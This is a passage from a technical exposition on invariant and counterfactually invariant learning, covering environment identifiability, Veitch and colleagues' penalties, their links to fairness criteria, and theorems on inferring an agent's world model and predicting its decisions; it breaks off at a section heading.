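All these methods require a record of which environment each data point came from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the usual practice of shuffling data before training destroys this information. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that in general a learner can't recover it from the inputs and labels alone.

Their example has two binary features and a binary label $Y$, with data drawn equally from two environments.

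| Process | Cause of $Y$ | $X_1 = Y$ in the two environments | $X_2 = Y$ in the two environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $X_1$ | 75%, 75% | 80%, 90% |
| Second | $X_2$ | 80%, 70% | 85%, 85% |

Under both processes, once the two environments are mixed, $X_1$ matches $Y$ in 75% of cases and $X_2$ matches $Y$ in 85%. The joint distributions are also identical. For instance, both features match $Y$ in $0.75 \times 0.85 = 63.75\%$ of cases. With environment labels, it is obvious which feature is stable. Lin and colleagues prove that such a rival process exists for any mixed distribution in a broad class.

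Some methods infer the environments from the errors of an ordinarily trained model. One of them, EIIL, reached 67.2% accuracy on coloured digits when the invariant feature was shape, but 17.8% when it was colour. Its built-in bias toward one answer suited only the first case. IRM, given the true environment labels, reached 66.4% and 84.7% in the same two cases.

Extra information can substitute for environment labels. Lin and colleagues infer environments from variables such as the time or place of each record, and derive necessary and sufficient conditions for this to work. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) sets out minimal assumptions for graph data with neither environment labels nor such variables. Knowing the order of events can help too. In each of the two processes, one feature is an effect of the label, whereas the coin and the wall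 are both in place before the reward. A mixed set of levels in which the two are sometimes apart can therefore identify the reward rule without environment labels, if no hidden cause interferes.

### Theorems from 2025 and 2026

Data from a few environments can identify much of a causal model when the learner observes the causal variables directly. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) proves that a base environment and two others are enough to identify the graph of a nonlinear model with any number of variables, provided that the functions linking the variables stay fixed and only the noise distributions shift. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) extends the result from the graph to the functions, for any acyclic model whose noise terms one could recover exactly from the observed variables. These results don't contradict the threshold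 $E > d_e$, which concerns the solutions of one training objective when the learner sees only mixtures of the relevant features.

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that, if the environments vary enough and leave the target's mechanism unchanged, a set of variables passes an invariance test exactly when it contains every direct cause of the target and none of its direct or indirect effects. The direct causes form the unique smallest such set, but a set that passes can also include variables that aren't causes. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion under different conditions. It requires that leaving out a true predictor breaks the invariance, that adding a spurious one does too, and that spurious predictors can't exactly make up for missing true ones.

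A causal effect can stop being identifiable when more of the model varies between environments. Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments*, consider a treatment and an outcome with a hidden confounder, where the treatment's effect on the outcome is the same in every environment. They can estimate this effect if only one other parameter of the model varies, but it is not identifiable if the noise in both the confounder and the treatment varies.

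### When the target's own mechanism changes

Most of these results require the target to depend on its causes in the same way in every environment. For a learned objective, the rule that produces the reward or rating must therefore stay the same between environments, which is doubtful when different people supply the ratings.

If only the noise changes, for example because one group of raters is less consistent, invariant causal prediction rejects even the true causes. IRM can still accept them because the average response is unchanged. If the average response changes, both methods fail. When interventions affect the target in at most a known number of environments, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a set of predictors if it is invariant across all but that many environments.

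Without the remedy, usually no set passes and the method returns nothing. Peters and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, if a wrong set does pass, another passing set contains only direct or indirect causes of the target, which limits the error.

Outside those assumptions, the method can report a false cause. Suppose that two groups of raters score answers for quality, and the second group is stricter by one point. The second group also happens to see only answers formatted as lists, and answers of more varied quality. Quality alone fails the test, because the second group's scores are a point lower for the same quality. Quality and formatting together pass, with the equation

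$$\text{score} = \text{quality} - \text{list} + \text{noise},$$

where "list" is 1 for a formatted answer and 0 otherwise. No other set passes, so the method reports that formatting lowers the score, although neither group of raters paid any attention to it.

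## Counterfactual invariance: why the right penalty depends on causal direction

Methods that look for a stable relationship across environments do not require the designer to know in advance which feature to distrust. A designer who can name that feature and has a record of it for every training example may need only one environment. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, develop this idea for text classifiers. They start from an informal test in which someone edits a detail that should not matter, such as changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", and checks whether the predicted sentiment changes. They find that the right way to train a classifier to pass such tests depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

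### The definition and the three parts of the input

Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the label and $Z$ the variable that should not affect the prediction. (This $Z$ has nothing to do with the sets called $Z$ in the theorems on imitation.) Write $X(z)$ for the input as it would have been had $Z$ been $z$. A predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

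except in a set of cases with probability zero.

The definition compares two versions of the same case. Suppose $Z$ is a film's genre and $f$ predicts a star rating from a review. If the film had been a romance instead of a comedy, the review would have named different actors and perhaps used different adjectives. An invariant predictor would give both reviews the same rating.

In the *causal direction*, the inputs cause the label. For example, readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it. In the *anti-causal direction*, the label causes the inputs, as when a film critic chooses a rating and then writes a review explaining it.

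A text has too many aspects to draw a causal graph of them all, so Veitch and colleagues divide it into three parts by how each relates to $Y$ and $Z$. In the examples below, the task is to predict a review's helpfulness votes, and $Z$ is the review's sentiment.

| Part of the input | Does $Z$ influence it? | Does it have a causal link to $Y$? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_Z^\perp$ | No | It may | The topic |
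| $X_Y^\perp$ | It may | No | The word "great" |
| $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ | Yes | Yes | Length, if enthusiastic reviewers write longer and more useful reviews |

$Y$ and $Z$ can also be correlated for reasons unrelated to the text. If people who review books tend to be more positive, and people who buy books are more likely to vote reviews helpful, product type is a confounder. Selection has the same effect if a data set includes only films with at least 100 reviews and only excellent horror films get that many. Veitch and colleagues call an association *purely spurious* if the rest of the text gives no further information about $Y$ once $X_Z^\perp$ and $Z$ are known.

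### The independence that an invariant predictor must satisfy

Ordinary data never include both $X(z)$ and $X(z')$ for the same review, so we cannot use them to check directly whether a predictor is invariant. But Veitch and colleagues prove that every invariant predictor satisfies an independence condition that we can test with ordinary data. Their Theorem 3.2 has three cases, in which $\perp$ means "is independent of" and a vertical bar means "given".

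| Causal structure | What an invariant $f$ satisfies |
|---|---|
| Anti-causal | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Causal, with no selection but possibly confounding | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| Causal, with no confounding but possibly selection, and a purely spurious association | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

The proof first shows that an invariant predictor can depend only on $X_Z^\perp$. The rest follows from the graphs. In the anti-causal graph, every path between $X_Z^\perp$ and $Z$ passes through $Y$, so the two are independent among cases with the same label. In the causal graph with a confounder, $X_Z^\perp$ and the confounder are separate causes of $Y$. They are independent in the full data but become correlated among cases with the same label, just as mathematics and sport became correlated when applicants were sorted by admission.

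Selecting cases by $Y$ and $Z$ makes $X_Z^\perp$ correlated with $Z$ even in the causal direction. Holding $Y$ fixed removes that correlation, but it would also create a new one through $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ if the association were not purely spurious. The theorem doesn't cover causal data with both confounding and selection.

Each independence gives a penalty to add to the training loss. Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, a distance between two probability distributions that is zero only if they are equal. For a predictor that outputs 0 or 1, it is proportional to the difference between the two groups in how often the output is 1. With binary $Y$ and $Z$, the *marginal penalty* is

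$$\text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z{=}0),\; P(f(X) \mid Z{=}1)\big)$$

and the *conditional penalty* is

$$\sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z{=}0, Y{=}y),\; P(f(X) \mid Z{=}1, Y{=}y)\big).$$

The marginal penalty suits causal data with confounding, and the conditional penalty suits anti-causal data and data with selection.

### Two worked examples

For an anti-causal example, let $Y$ be a fair coin. $Z$ equals $Y$ in 80% of cases, and a word $X_1$ copies $Y$ with 90% accuracy whatever $Z$ is. The predictor $f(X) = X_1$ is invariant. When $Z = 1$, the label is 1 in 80% of cases, so $X_1$ is 1 with probability

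$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

When $Z = 0$, the same calculation gives 0.26.

For a causal example, let $X_1$ and $U$ be independent fair coins, let $Z = U$, and let $Y$ be 1 with probability $0.1 + 0.4X_1 + 0.4U$. The predictor $f(X) = X_1$ is again invariant, because $Z$ does not affect $X_1$. Among cases with $Y = 1$, the share with $X_1 = 1$ is $0.9/(0.9 + 0.5)$, or 64%, when $Z = 1$, and $0.5/(0.5 + 0.1)$, or 83%, when $Z = 0$. The share is higher when $Z = 0$ because $U$ is then 0, so $X_1$ is more likely to be the reason the label is 1.

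| Example | Cases compared | $X_1 = 1$ when $Z = 1$ | $X_1 = 1$ when $Z = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | All | 74% | 26% |
| Anti-causal | $Y = 1$ | 90% | 90% |
| Anti-causal | $Y = 0$ | 10% | 10% |
| Causal | All | 50% | 50% |
| Causal | $Y = 1$ | 64% | 83% |
| Causal | $Y = 0$ | 17% | 36% |

The invariant predictor therefore has a positive marginal penalty in the anti-causal example and a positive conditional penalty in the causal one. In both examples, the penalty that matches the causal direction is zero.

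The wrong penalty can make a predictor more sensitive to $Z$. Suppose the anti-causal text also contains a second word, $X_2$, that copies $Z$ exactly. To reduce the marginal penalty to zero, the predictor must output 1 equally often in both groups, although the label is 1 far more often when $Z = 1$. It can do this by using $X_2$ to change some correct 1s to 0s when $Z = 1$, or some correct 0s to 1s when $Z = 0$. Its accuracy is then at most 67%, compared with 90% for a predictor that uses only $X_1$, and at that accuracy changing $Z$ would change 32% of its predictions.

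A causal process with selection can produce the same joint distribution as the anti-causal example. Let $X_1$ be a fair coin, let $Y$ copy it with 90% accuracy, and let $Z$ be an unrelated coin. Keeping every case where $Z$ equals $Y$ and a quarter of the rest gives that distribution. The theorem prescribes the conditional penalty for both processes, so a designer who could not tell them apart would still choose the right penalty.

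### What invariance guarantees on shifted data

An invariant predictor gives up information that helps in training, and the compensation is better performance after a shift. Veitch and colleagues call two settings *causally compatible* if they have the same causal graph and the same label frequencies and differ only in the confounder's distribution or the rule of selection. Their Theorem 4.2 considers the invariant predictor with the lowest squared error or cross-entropy loss in training. This predictor also has the lowest loss of all invariant predictors in every compatible setting, provided that one of these conditions holds:

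- the data are anti-causal;
- the data are causal with no confounding, and the association is purely spurious;
- the data are causal with no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the confounder $U$ simply adds to the effect of $X_Z^\perp$, so that $Y = g(X_Z^\perp) + \tilde g(U) + \text{noise}$, where the noise averages zero for every value of $X_Z^\perp$.

In the anti-causal case, the best invariant prediction is the average of $Y$ given $X_Z^\perp$. We can compute this average using Bayes' rule from $P(X_Z^\perp \mid Y)$, which the confounder and the selection rule don't affect, and $P(Y)$, which by assumption stays the same. The causal case with confounding needs additivity. Without it, the confounder could change how $X_Z^\perp$ affects $Y$, so the relationship learned in training might not hold elsewhere.

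In the anti-causal example with the extra word, the predictor with the lowest training loss uses both words. When $X_1$ is 1, it assigns $Y = 1$ a probability of 97% if $X_2$ is also 1 and 69% if it isn't. Its squared error in training is 0.075, compared with 0.090 for the best invariant predictor. In a new setting where $Z$ equals $Y$ in 20% of cases, the two-word predictor's error rises to 0.154, while the invariant predictor's stays at 0.090.

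Requiring fixed label frequencies is restrictive. In the causal example, $P(Y{=}1)$ is $0.3 + 0.4\,P(U{=}1)$, so any change in $P(U{=}1)$ changes the label frequency, and the theorem no longer applies.

The theorem compares invariant predictors only with one another. Theorem 4.4 shows that the best invariant predictor need not have the lowest worst-case loss across compatible settings. Suppose the phrase "funniest film of the year" appears only in reviews that are both positive and about comedies. The phrase is proof of a positive review in any setting, but an invariant predictor must ignore it because the phrase would not have appeared if the film had been a drama.

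The invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case loss if the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the association is purely spurious, $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ adds no information about $Y$ once $X_Z^\perp$ and $Z$ are known, and no value of $Z$ determines $Y$. The last condition, called *overlap*, is similar to the positive-probability condition. If $Z$ equals $Y$ in every training case, the conditional penalty can't be calculated, because some of the groups it compares are empty.

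### Experiments on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties by fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In a synthetic test, $Y$ was whether the review gave a high rating. A random variable $Z$ determined which of two meaningless suffixes they attached to common words such as "the". They then sampled reviews so that $Z$ matched $Y$ in 30% of cases. These data are anti-causal because reviewers write the text to explain their score.

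With the conditional penalty, swapping the suffixes changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of reviews. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. A strong enough marginal penalty made the predicted probabilities stable, but accuracy was then very low.

They then used the star rating, high or low, as $Z$, a stand-in for sentiment, and tested the model's sensitivity by swapping positive and negative adjectives. In the anti-causal task, the model predicted whether the product was tagged "Clothing". The conditional penalty reduced the model's sensitivity to the swaps, whereas the marginal penalty increased it. The worked example suggests that this happens because a model under the wrong penalty has to use $Z$ to even out its predictions between groups.

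In the causal task, which was to predict helpfulness, the marginal penalty reduced sensitivity. This task is less natural than the first. To control the correlation, the experiment used different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful, so the star rating affected the label directly rather than through a hidden common cause.

The experiments also tested models trained on data where $Y$ and $Z$ matched in 30% of cases on data with other match rates. Models without a penalty became much less accurate as the correlation reversed, and in the helpfulness task they did worse than chance when $Y$ and $Z$ matched in 80% of cases. Models with the right penalty did better than those without one on the shifted data and somewhat worse on data like the training set.

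The last test used a correlation already present in the data. MNLI consists of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Pairs whose second sentence contains a word such as "not" are much more likely to be contradictions. Annotators received a label and wrote the second sentence to fit it, so the data are anti-causal. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, with only a small loss of overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training.

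The MNLI result is probably the best evidence that choosing the penalty by causal direction works outside constructed data. But it measures accuracy within groups, and a model can become more accurate in its worst group without being invariant for individual sentences.

### Why independence does not imply invariance

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that the independences in Theorem 3.2 are necessary but not sufficient for invariance. Independence is a property of a distribution, so it doesn't guarantee that invariance holds in each individual case.

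To see the difference, suppose that film reviews contain a word $W$ that matches the rating with 90% accuracy in comedies and romances alike. In one possible world, each reviewer would have used the same word whatever the genre. In another, each reviewer has one reaction to comedies and a separate reaction to romances. Each reaction matches the rating with 90% accuracy, independently of the other, and the genre determines which of them gets into the text. The predictor $f(X) = W$ satisfies $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ in both worlds. Changing the genre would never change its prediction in the first world, but in the second it would do so in

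$$2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$$

of cases. Since both worlds produce the same data, no penalty calculated from the data can distinguish between them. Assigning genres to reviewers at random would not help, because each reviewer would still write only one of the two texts.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that the gap can be as large as possible. Suppose a binary prediction is 1 in half of all cases whether $Z$ is 0 or 1. In each case, the prediction can always be 0, always be 1, copy $Z$ or do the opposite of $Z$. If a share $\lambda$ of cases is always 0 and an equal share always 1, the other two types must have shares of $\tfrac12 - \lambda$ each. The prediction is then unaffected by $Z$ in a share $2\lambda$ of cases, where $\lambda$ can be anything from 0, when every prediction flips with $Z$, to $\tfrac12$, when none does.

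No set of independences implies any lower bound on the share of unaffected cases, though knowing the actual frequencies can give one. For example, if the prediction is 0 in 90% of cases for both values of $Z$, the same calculation shows that at least 80% of cases are unaffected.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that, among discrete models that satisfy the independences, the invariant ones have measure zero. For almost all discrete models, the only invariant functions are those that use no variable that $Z$ affects. If $Z$ affects every variable, only constant predictions are invariant.

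This second result matters less in practice than it may seem to, because designers often know something specific about what $Z$ affects when they choose it. In the synthetic reviews, $Z$ was built to change only the suffixes. Fawkes and Evans themselves give an exception, in which $Z$ adds either 0 or 2 to a number and the outcome depends only on whether the number is odd or even. But if $Z$ is something like a writer's background, which may affect almost everything in a text, their result is a serious warning.

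The independence can also be misleading if some values of $Z$ are missing from the training data, or if a hidden common cause of $Z$ and $X$ cancels an effect of $Z$ on the prediction.

The right penalty can work better than these worst cases suggest. In the anti-causal example with the extra word, a predictor with zero conditional penalty has the same output distribution for both values of $Z$ once the label is fixed. Its loss would therefore be the same if it treated every text as having $Z = 1$, so using the extra word doesn't lower its loss. With squared error or cross-entropy, the invariant predictor then has the lowest loss among such predictors. This argument requires the text to show the features unaffected by $Z$ separately from the traces of $Z$, as it did in the suffix example but not in the example of reviewers with two reactions.

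### The link to fairness criteria

Fairness research uses the same three conditions under other names. If $Z$ is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. The condition $f(X) \perp Z$ is *demographic parity*, which requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups. The condition $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ is *equalized odds*, which requires those rates to be equal across groups among people with the same true outcome. Demographic parity and equalized odds are usually incompatible, and Theorem 3.2 shows which of them a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies.

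In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) extend the correspondence and claim that it also holds in reverse. In one of their examples, race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime but not whether a person commits one. A predictor of reoffending is then counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies demographic parity. The matching criterion is equalized odds when selection depends on the label and *calibration* when selection depends on the predictors. Calibration means that, among people who receive the same prediction, the outcome occurs at the same rate in every group.

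They checked this on census income data with a simulated protected attribute. For a predictor designed to be counterfactually fair, the gap between groups on the matching criterion was at most 0.004 in all three cases, while the gaps on the other criteria ranged from 0.08 to 0.82. These results support the claim that counterfactual fairness implies the matching group criterion, but they do not test the converse, because the predictor was counterfactually fair by design.

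Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, gives a counterexample to the claim that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. Suppose group membership affects a test score, and a predictor rates people by how many standard deviations they score above or below the average, with both computed within their own group. If scores are normally distributed in each group, the ratings have the same distribution in every group, so demographic parity holds. But whether a person would have had the same rating in the other group depends on the correlation between the scores they would have had in each group, which no experiment can measure.

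The two positions are compatible because Anthis and Veitch assume faithfulness between the group, the label and the prediction. In Silva's example, group membership influences the rating both through the score and through the correction for the group average, and these influences cancel exactly, which violates faithfulness. Faithfulness is more doubtful for a trained predictor than for a natural process, because training with a penalty searches for predictors that satisfy the independence, including those that do so by cancellation.

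### Later methods

Later work by Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2024), *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, proves that a conditional independence can guarantee a weaker form of invariance. Among cases with the same recorded features, the distribution of predictions must stay the same whatever value $Z$ is set to. The proof assumes that the designer knows the causal graph, has recorded the variables needed to block non-causal routes, and could in principle recover the relevant noise terms from the observed data. The last assumption excludes reviewers with a hidden second reaction, because one noise term would have to determine what the reviewer wrote about either genre.

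The penalty used by Quinzan and colleagues, HSCIC, can handle continuous variables and several attributes at once. It performed about as well as the penalties of Veitch and colleagues in the two settings they had studied, even though the theorem's assumption of no confounding between $Y$ and $Z$ did not hold there. Quinzan and colleagues stress that invariance generally can't be tested with observational data, so they could measure it only in simulations or with an estimated causal model. The data can't determine the penalty's weight either. Quinzan and colleagues recommend deciding how much accuracy to give up and then using the largest weight that stays within that limit.

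*Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) introduced CIRCE, a competing penalty. In one of the paper's synthetic tests, HSCIC became less effective as the dimension of the data increased and failed completely at 20 dimensions.

A model may also have to ignore several attributes that are related to the label in different ways. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove that no single independence constraint is right for all such relations. Their method selects a constraint for each attribute. On images of digits whose colour was misleading and whose rotation varied, it reached 54.1% accuracy, compared with 39.6% for IRM and 25.2% for ordinary training. Guessing would give about 50%, so the right constraints kept the model from being misled but left it only slightly more accurate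 than guessing.

### Why counterfactual pairs avoid the gap

A designer who has both versions of a case, $X(z)$ and $X(z')$, can include the difference between $f(X(z))$ and $f(X(z'))$ in the training loss. If this difference is always zero, the predictor is invariant by definition, and the designer doesn't have to infer invariance for individual cases from distributions. In the example of reviewers with two reactions, the word would differ between the two versions in 18% of true pairs, which would show that the predictor that repeats it is not invariant.

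Pairs have two other advantages. The difference between a pair's two predictions doesn't involve $Y$, so the designer can enforce invariance without knowing whether the data are causal or anti-causal. The guarantees for shifted data still depend on the causal direction. Pairs also work when $Z$ and $Y$ are perfectly correlated in the original data, because they supply the combinations of $Z$ and $Y$ that are missing.

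True pairs are hard to get because nobody can observe what a reviewer would have written about another film. A person or a program has to construct the second version, and its accuracy depends on the assumptions used to construct it. For example, an editor who changes an actor's name but leaves the jokes in place assumes that genre affects nothing else. Veitch and colleagues add that learning to generalize from edited examples may also be hard, which experiments with edited text would need to test.

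Generative models can produce counterfactual pairs of images. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) describes a method that assumes a causal graph, generates the image that would have resulted from a change to an effect, and penalizes any change in the predicted cause. If the graph is wrong, the method enforces the wrong invariance. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) instead measures counterfactual invariance in a trained model and provides a statistical test for it.

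### What the designer must know beforehand

The penalties require the designer to name $Z$. *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) partly automates this by estimating which attributes have a causal effect on the label, but it has no guarantee on anti-causal data. The designer also needs the value of $Z$, or a good substitute, for each training example. A star rating is an imperfect substitute for sentiment, so a model can satisfy the penalty for the rating and still respond to the part of sentiment the rating misses. Length is easier to record, and *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it as an example of $Z$ when applying Veitch and colleagues' definition to reward models, which score a language model's answers.

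The causal direction depends on how the labels were collected, so a task's name may not reveal it. Kaddour and colleagues reproduce a classification in which summarization is causal, predicting a review's sentiment is anti-causal, and translation and question answering are mixed. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) lists topic classification as causal, but Veitch and colleagues treat predicting a product's category from a review as anti-causal. Both can be right, because the text causes the label when annotators read a text and then choose its topic, but the label causes the text when a shop assigns the category and customers then write about the product.

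In the causal direction, the designer must also know whether the correlation comes from confounding or selection. Kaur and colleagues show that one can sometimes infer the type of relation from data, for example when every attribute is recorded and all those correlated with the label have the same type of relation to it. They conclude that, in general, someone has to supply this information.

Knowing the direction and the source of the correlation may still not be enough to choose the right penalty. Suppose a model predicts the reward for a given path from a picture of a CoinRun level, $Z$ is the wall's position, and the coin is at the wall in 95% of levels. The coin's position causes the reward, so the data are causal, and there is no selection. Those two facts favor the marginal penalty, but it would count against a predictor that used only the coin. The level design determines where both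 the coin and the wall go, so that predictor's outputs would be correlated with the wall. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation: their graphs require $X_Z^\perp$ to be independent of $Z$ unless selection or the label links them, and if the two have a common cause, the penalty discards useful information. A pair of pictures that differ only in the wall's position would avoid the problem.

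## What a trained agent's behaviour reveals about its objective

Even after choosing data and penalties carefully, a designer may not know what the trained agent is pursuing, because each of its decisions reflects both a goal and beliefs about how to reach it. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin may be aiming for the wall, or it may be aiming for the coin and failing to recognise it. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved several theorems about how much of an agent's beliefs an observer can recover by already knowing its goal, and how well past behaviour predicts decisions in new situations.

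### Recovering a world model when the observer knows the goal

A thermostat illustrates why success under changing conditions is evidence of a world model. Levine imagines someone wiring a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature drops, the thermostat turns the air conditioner on and makes the room even colder. An agent that kept the room comfortable after every such rewiring would need some way to keep track of which device does what.

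Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turn this intuition into a theorem. Their agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on the state of the environment. A *local intervention* changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by setting it to a constant or flipping 0 to 1. The experimenter can also hide some of the agent's inputs, or choose among interventions at random with stated probabilities. The agent knows which intervention or mixture applies. Its *regret* is how much less expected utility it gets than the best possible policy would.

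If the agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that influence the utility. If its regret is at most $\delta$, they determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains this by working backwards from the utility. To keep the utility high, the agent must take account of its direct causes, then of the causes of those causes, and so on.

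The theorem has exceptions, but only in finely tuned environments. For example, a variable might change the spread of an outcome but not its average. An agent that maximizes average utility has no reason to respond to such a variable, so its decisions contain no information about it.

The proof recovers the model by varying a mixture of interventions until the agent changes its decision. Take the two coins $X$ and $Y$, whose records fit a forward, a reversed and a common-cause model equally well. An agent bets on $Y$ without seeing either coin and earns 1 if it is right. The experimenter sets $Y$ to 0 with probability $\alpha$, otherwise sets $X$ to 1, and tells the agent the value of $\alpha$. Let $p$ be the agent's estimate of $P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1))$. The agent should bet on 1 as long as $(1-\alpha)p$ is above one half, so if it switches at $\alpha^*$,

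$$p = \frac{1}{2(1-\alpha^*)}.$$

A switch at $\alpha^* = 0.44$ implies that $p$ is about 0.9, as in the forward model. In the other two models, $p$ is 0.5, so the agent bets on 0 for any $\alpha$ above zero.

A second test distinguishes those two models. The experimenter sets $Y$ to 1 with probability 0.6 and to 0 otherwise, and this time the agent sees $X$. In the reversed model, $X$ still takes the value of $Y$, so the agent should bet that $Y$ equals $X$. In the common-cause model, $X$ now gives no information about $Y$, so the agent should always bet on 1.

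An observer can estimate $p$ less exactly from the behaviour of an imperfect agent. If the true $p$ is 0.9 and the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, the agent might switch a little too early or too late, and the observer's estimate could be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.95.

The calculation works only because the observer knows the payoffs. Richens and Everitt assume a known utility function, so their theorem shows what an agent's competence implies about its environment, not its objective. They also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out the best policy for any utility that depends on the same variables. Evidence that an agent has a good world model is therefore no evidence about which goal it will use the model for.

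The theorem also doesn't remove the limits on what an agent can learn from training data. If the data fit all three coin models and nothing else favours the right one, the agent has no reliable way to bet well under every intervention. Richens and Everitt describe this as a hidden causal discovery problem inside the task of adapting to new conditions.

The theorem would be difficult to use on a real agent because it requires low regret under interventions on every environment variable and assumes that the observer can query the policy exactly. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments an observer would need if each returned only a sampled action. The theorem also excludes *mediated* tasks, in which the decision affects the utility by changing the environment. CoinRun is one such task, because the agent's movements determine what it touches next. Richens and Everitt expect the result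 to extend to mediated tasks, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a paper on this extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

In the planning paper, the agent doesn't know which shift has occurred. It keeps a joint belief about the state of the world and the domain it is in, and uses that belief to plan. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues the search for theorems about what robust decision-making under uncertainty requires.

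### Agents that can pursue many goals

Giving an agent different tasks may be easier than intervening on every part of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a companion theorem for this case in *General agents contain world models*. The agent receives a goal as an instruction, such as "clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger". A goal with $n$ steps in sequence has *depth* $n$. The theorem requires that the agent see the whole state of the environment, and that the environment have finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and a route from any state to any other.

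Suppose an observer wants to know the probability $P$ that pressing a button opens a door. The observer tells the agent to press it ten times and offers a choice of two targets: the door opens at most $r$ times, or it opens more than $r$ times. A competent agent pursues whichever target it is more likely to achieve. As $r$ rises, the agent switches from the second target to the first when $r$ reaches the median number of openings. A switch at $r = 7$ means that $P$ is between about 0.64 and 0.74, and more presses would narrow the range.

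For an agent that succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent on goals up to depth $n$, the error in the extracted probability $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P = 0.5$ and $n = 51$, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent and at most 0.2 for one that succeeds only a quarter as often. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences. By contrast, an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

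Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the extracted model still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The extracted model predicts the next state after each action, but unlike a causal model, it does not determine the causal direction between two variables that change in the same time step. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

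This theorem also assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal, because the agent is supposed to pursue whatever the instruction specifies. That is a strong assumption for an agent that may have misgeneralized. If the agent competently pursued a different goal, the observer could misread its choices and extract the wrong probabilities.

In a variant of the theorem, the agent only has to be competent by the standards of its own world model. The method then recovers the agent's beliefs, whether or not they are true, but it still requires knowing the agent's goal.

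### When past decisions predict new ones

The extraction methods need an agent that responds well to many interventions or goals. More often, an observer has records from one setting and wants to know what the agent will do in another. Bellot and colleagues study an agent that maximizes the expected value of a utility $Y$ between 0 and 1, according to an internal causal model. The observer can't see this model but sees what follows each decision $d$ in training.

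An agent is *grounded* in a setting if its internal model gives the true probabilities for the results of every decision it could make there. Reinforcement learning might plausibly produce such an agent. Grounding does not cover interventions on variables other than the agent's decisions, so a medical agent can be right about the effects of its own treatments but wrong about what happens when someone else changes a patient's blood pressure.

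The observer can rule out a decision if no internal model consistent with the records makes it optimal. The agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

Suppose that an outside intervention will hold a variable $Z$ at the value $z$, and that the agent sees a context $c$ before deciding. Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 1 allows an observer to rule out decision $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

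$$\frac{s_d\,m_d}{s_d+u_d} > \frac{s_{d^*}m_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}{s_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}.$$

The formula compares the worst case for $d$ with the best case for $d^*$.

- $s_d$ is the share of recorded cases under decision $d$ in which the context was $c$ and $Z$ was already $z$. Holding $Z$ at $z$ changes nothing in these cases.
- $m_d$ is the average utility in those same cases, so the records supply it directly.
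- $u_d$ is the share of cases in which $Z$ had some other value. The records don't show what these cases would look like with $Z$ held at $z$.

To get the first fraction, we assume that all the unknown cases end up in context $c$ with a utility of 0, and for the second, that they all end up there with a utility of 1. If $d$ still scores higher, it is better than $d^*$ under every possible internal model. Otherwise, $d^*$ is at least as good as $d$ under some model consistent with the records.

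### A medical system with two possible models

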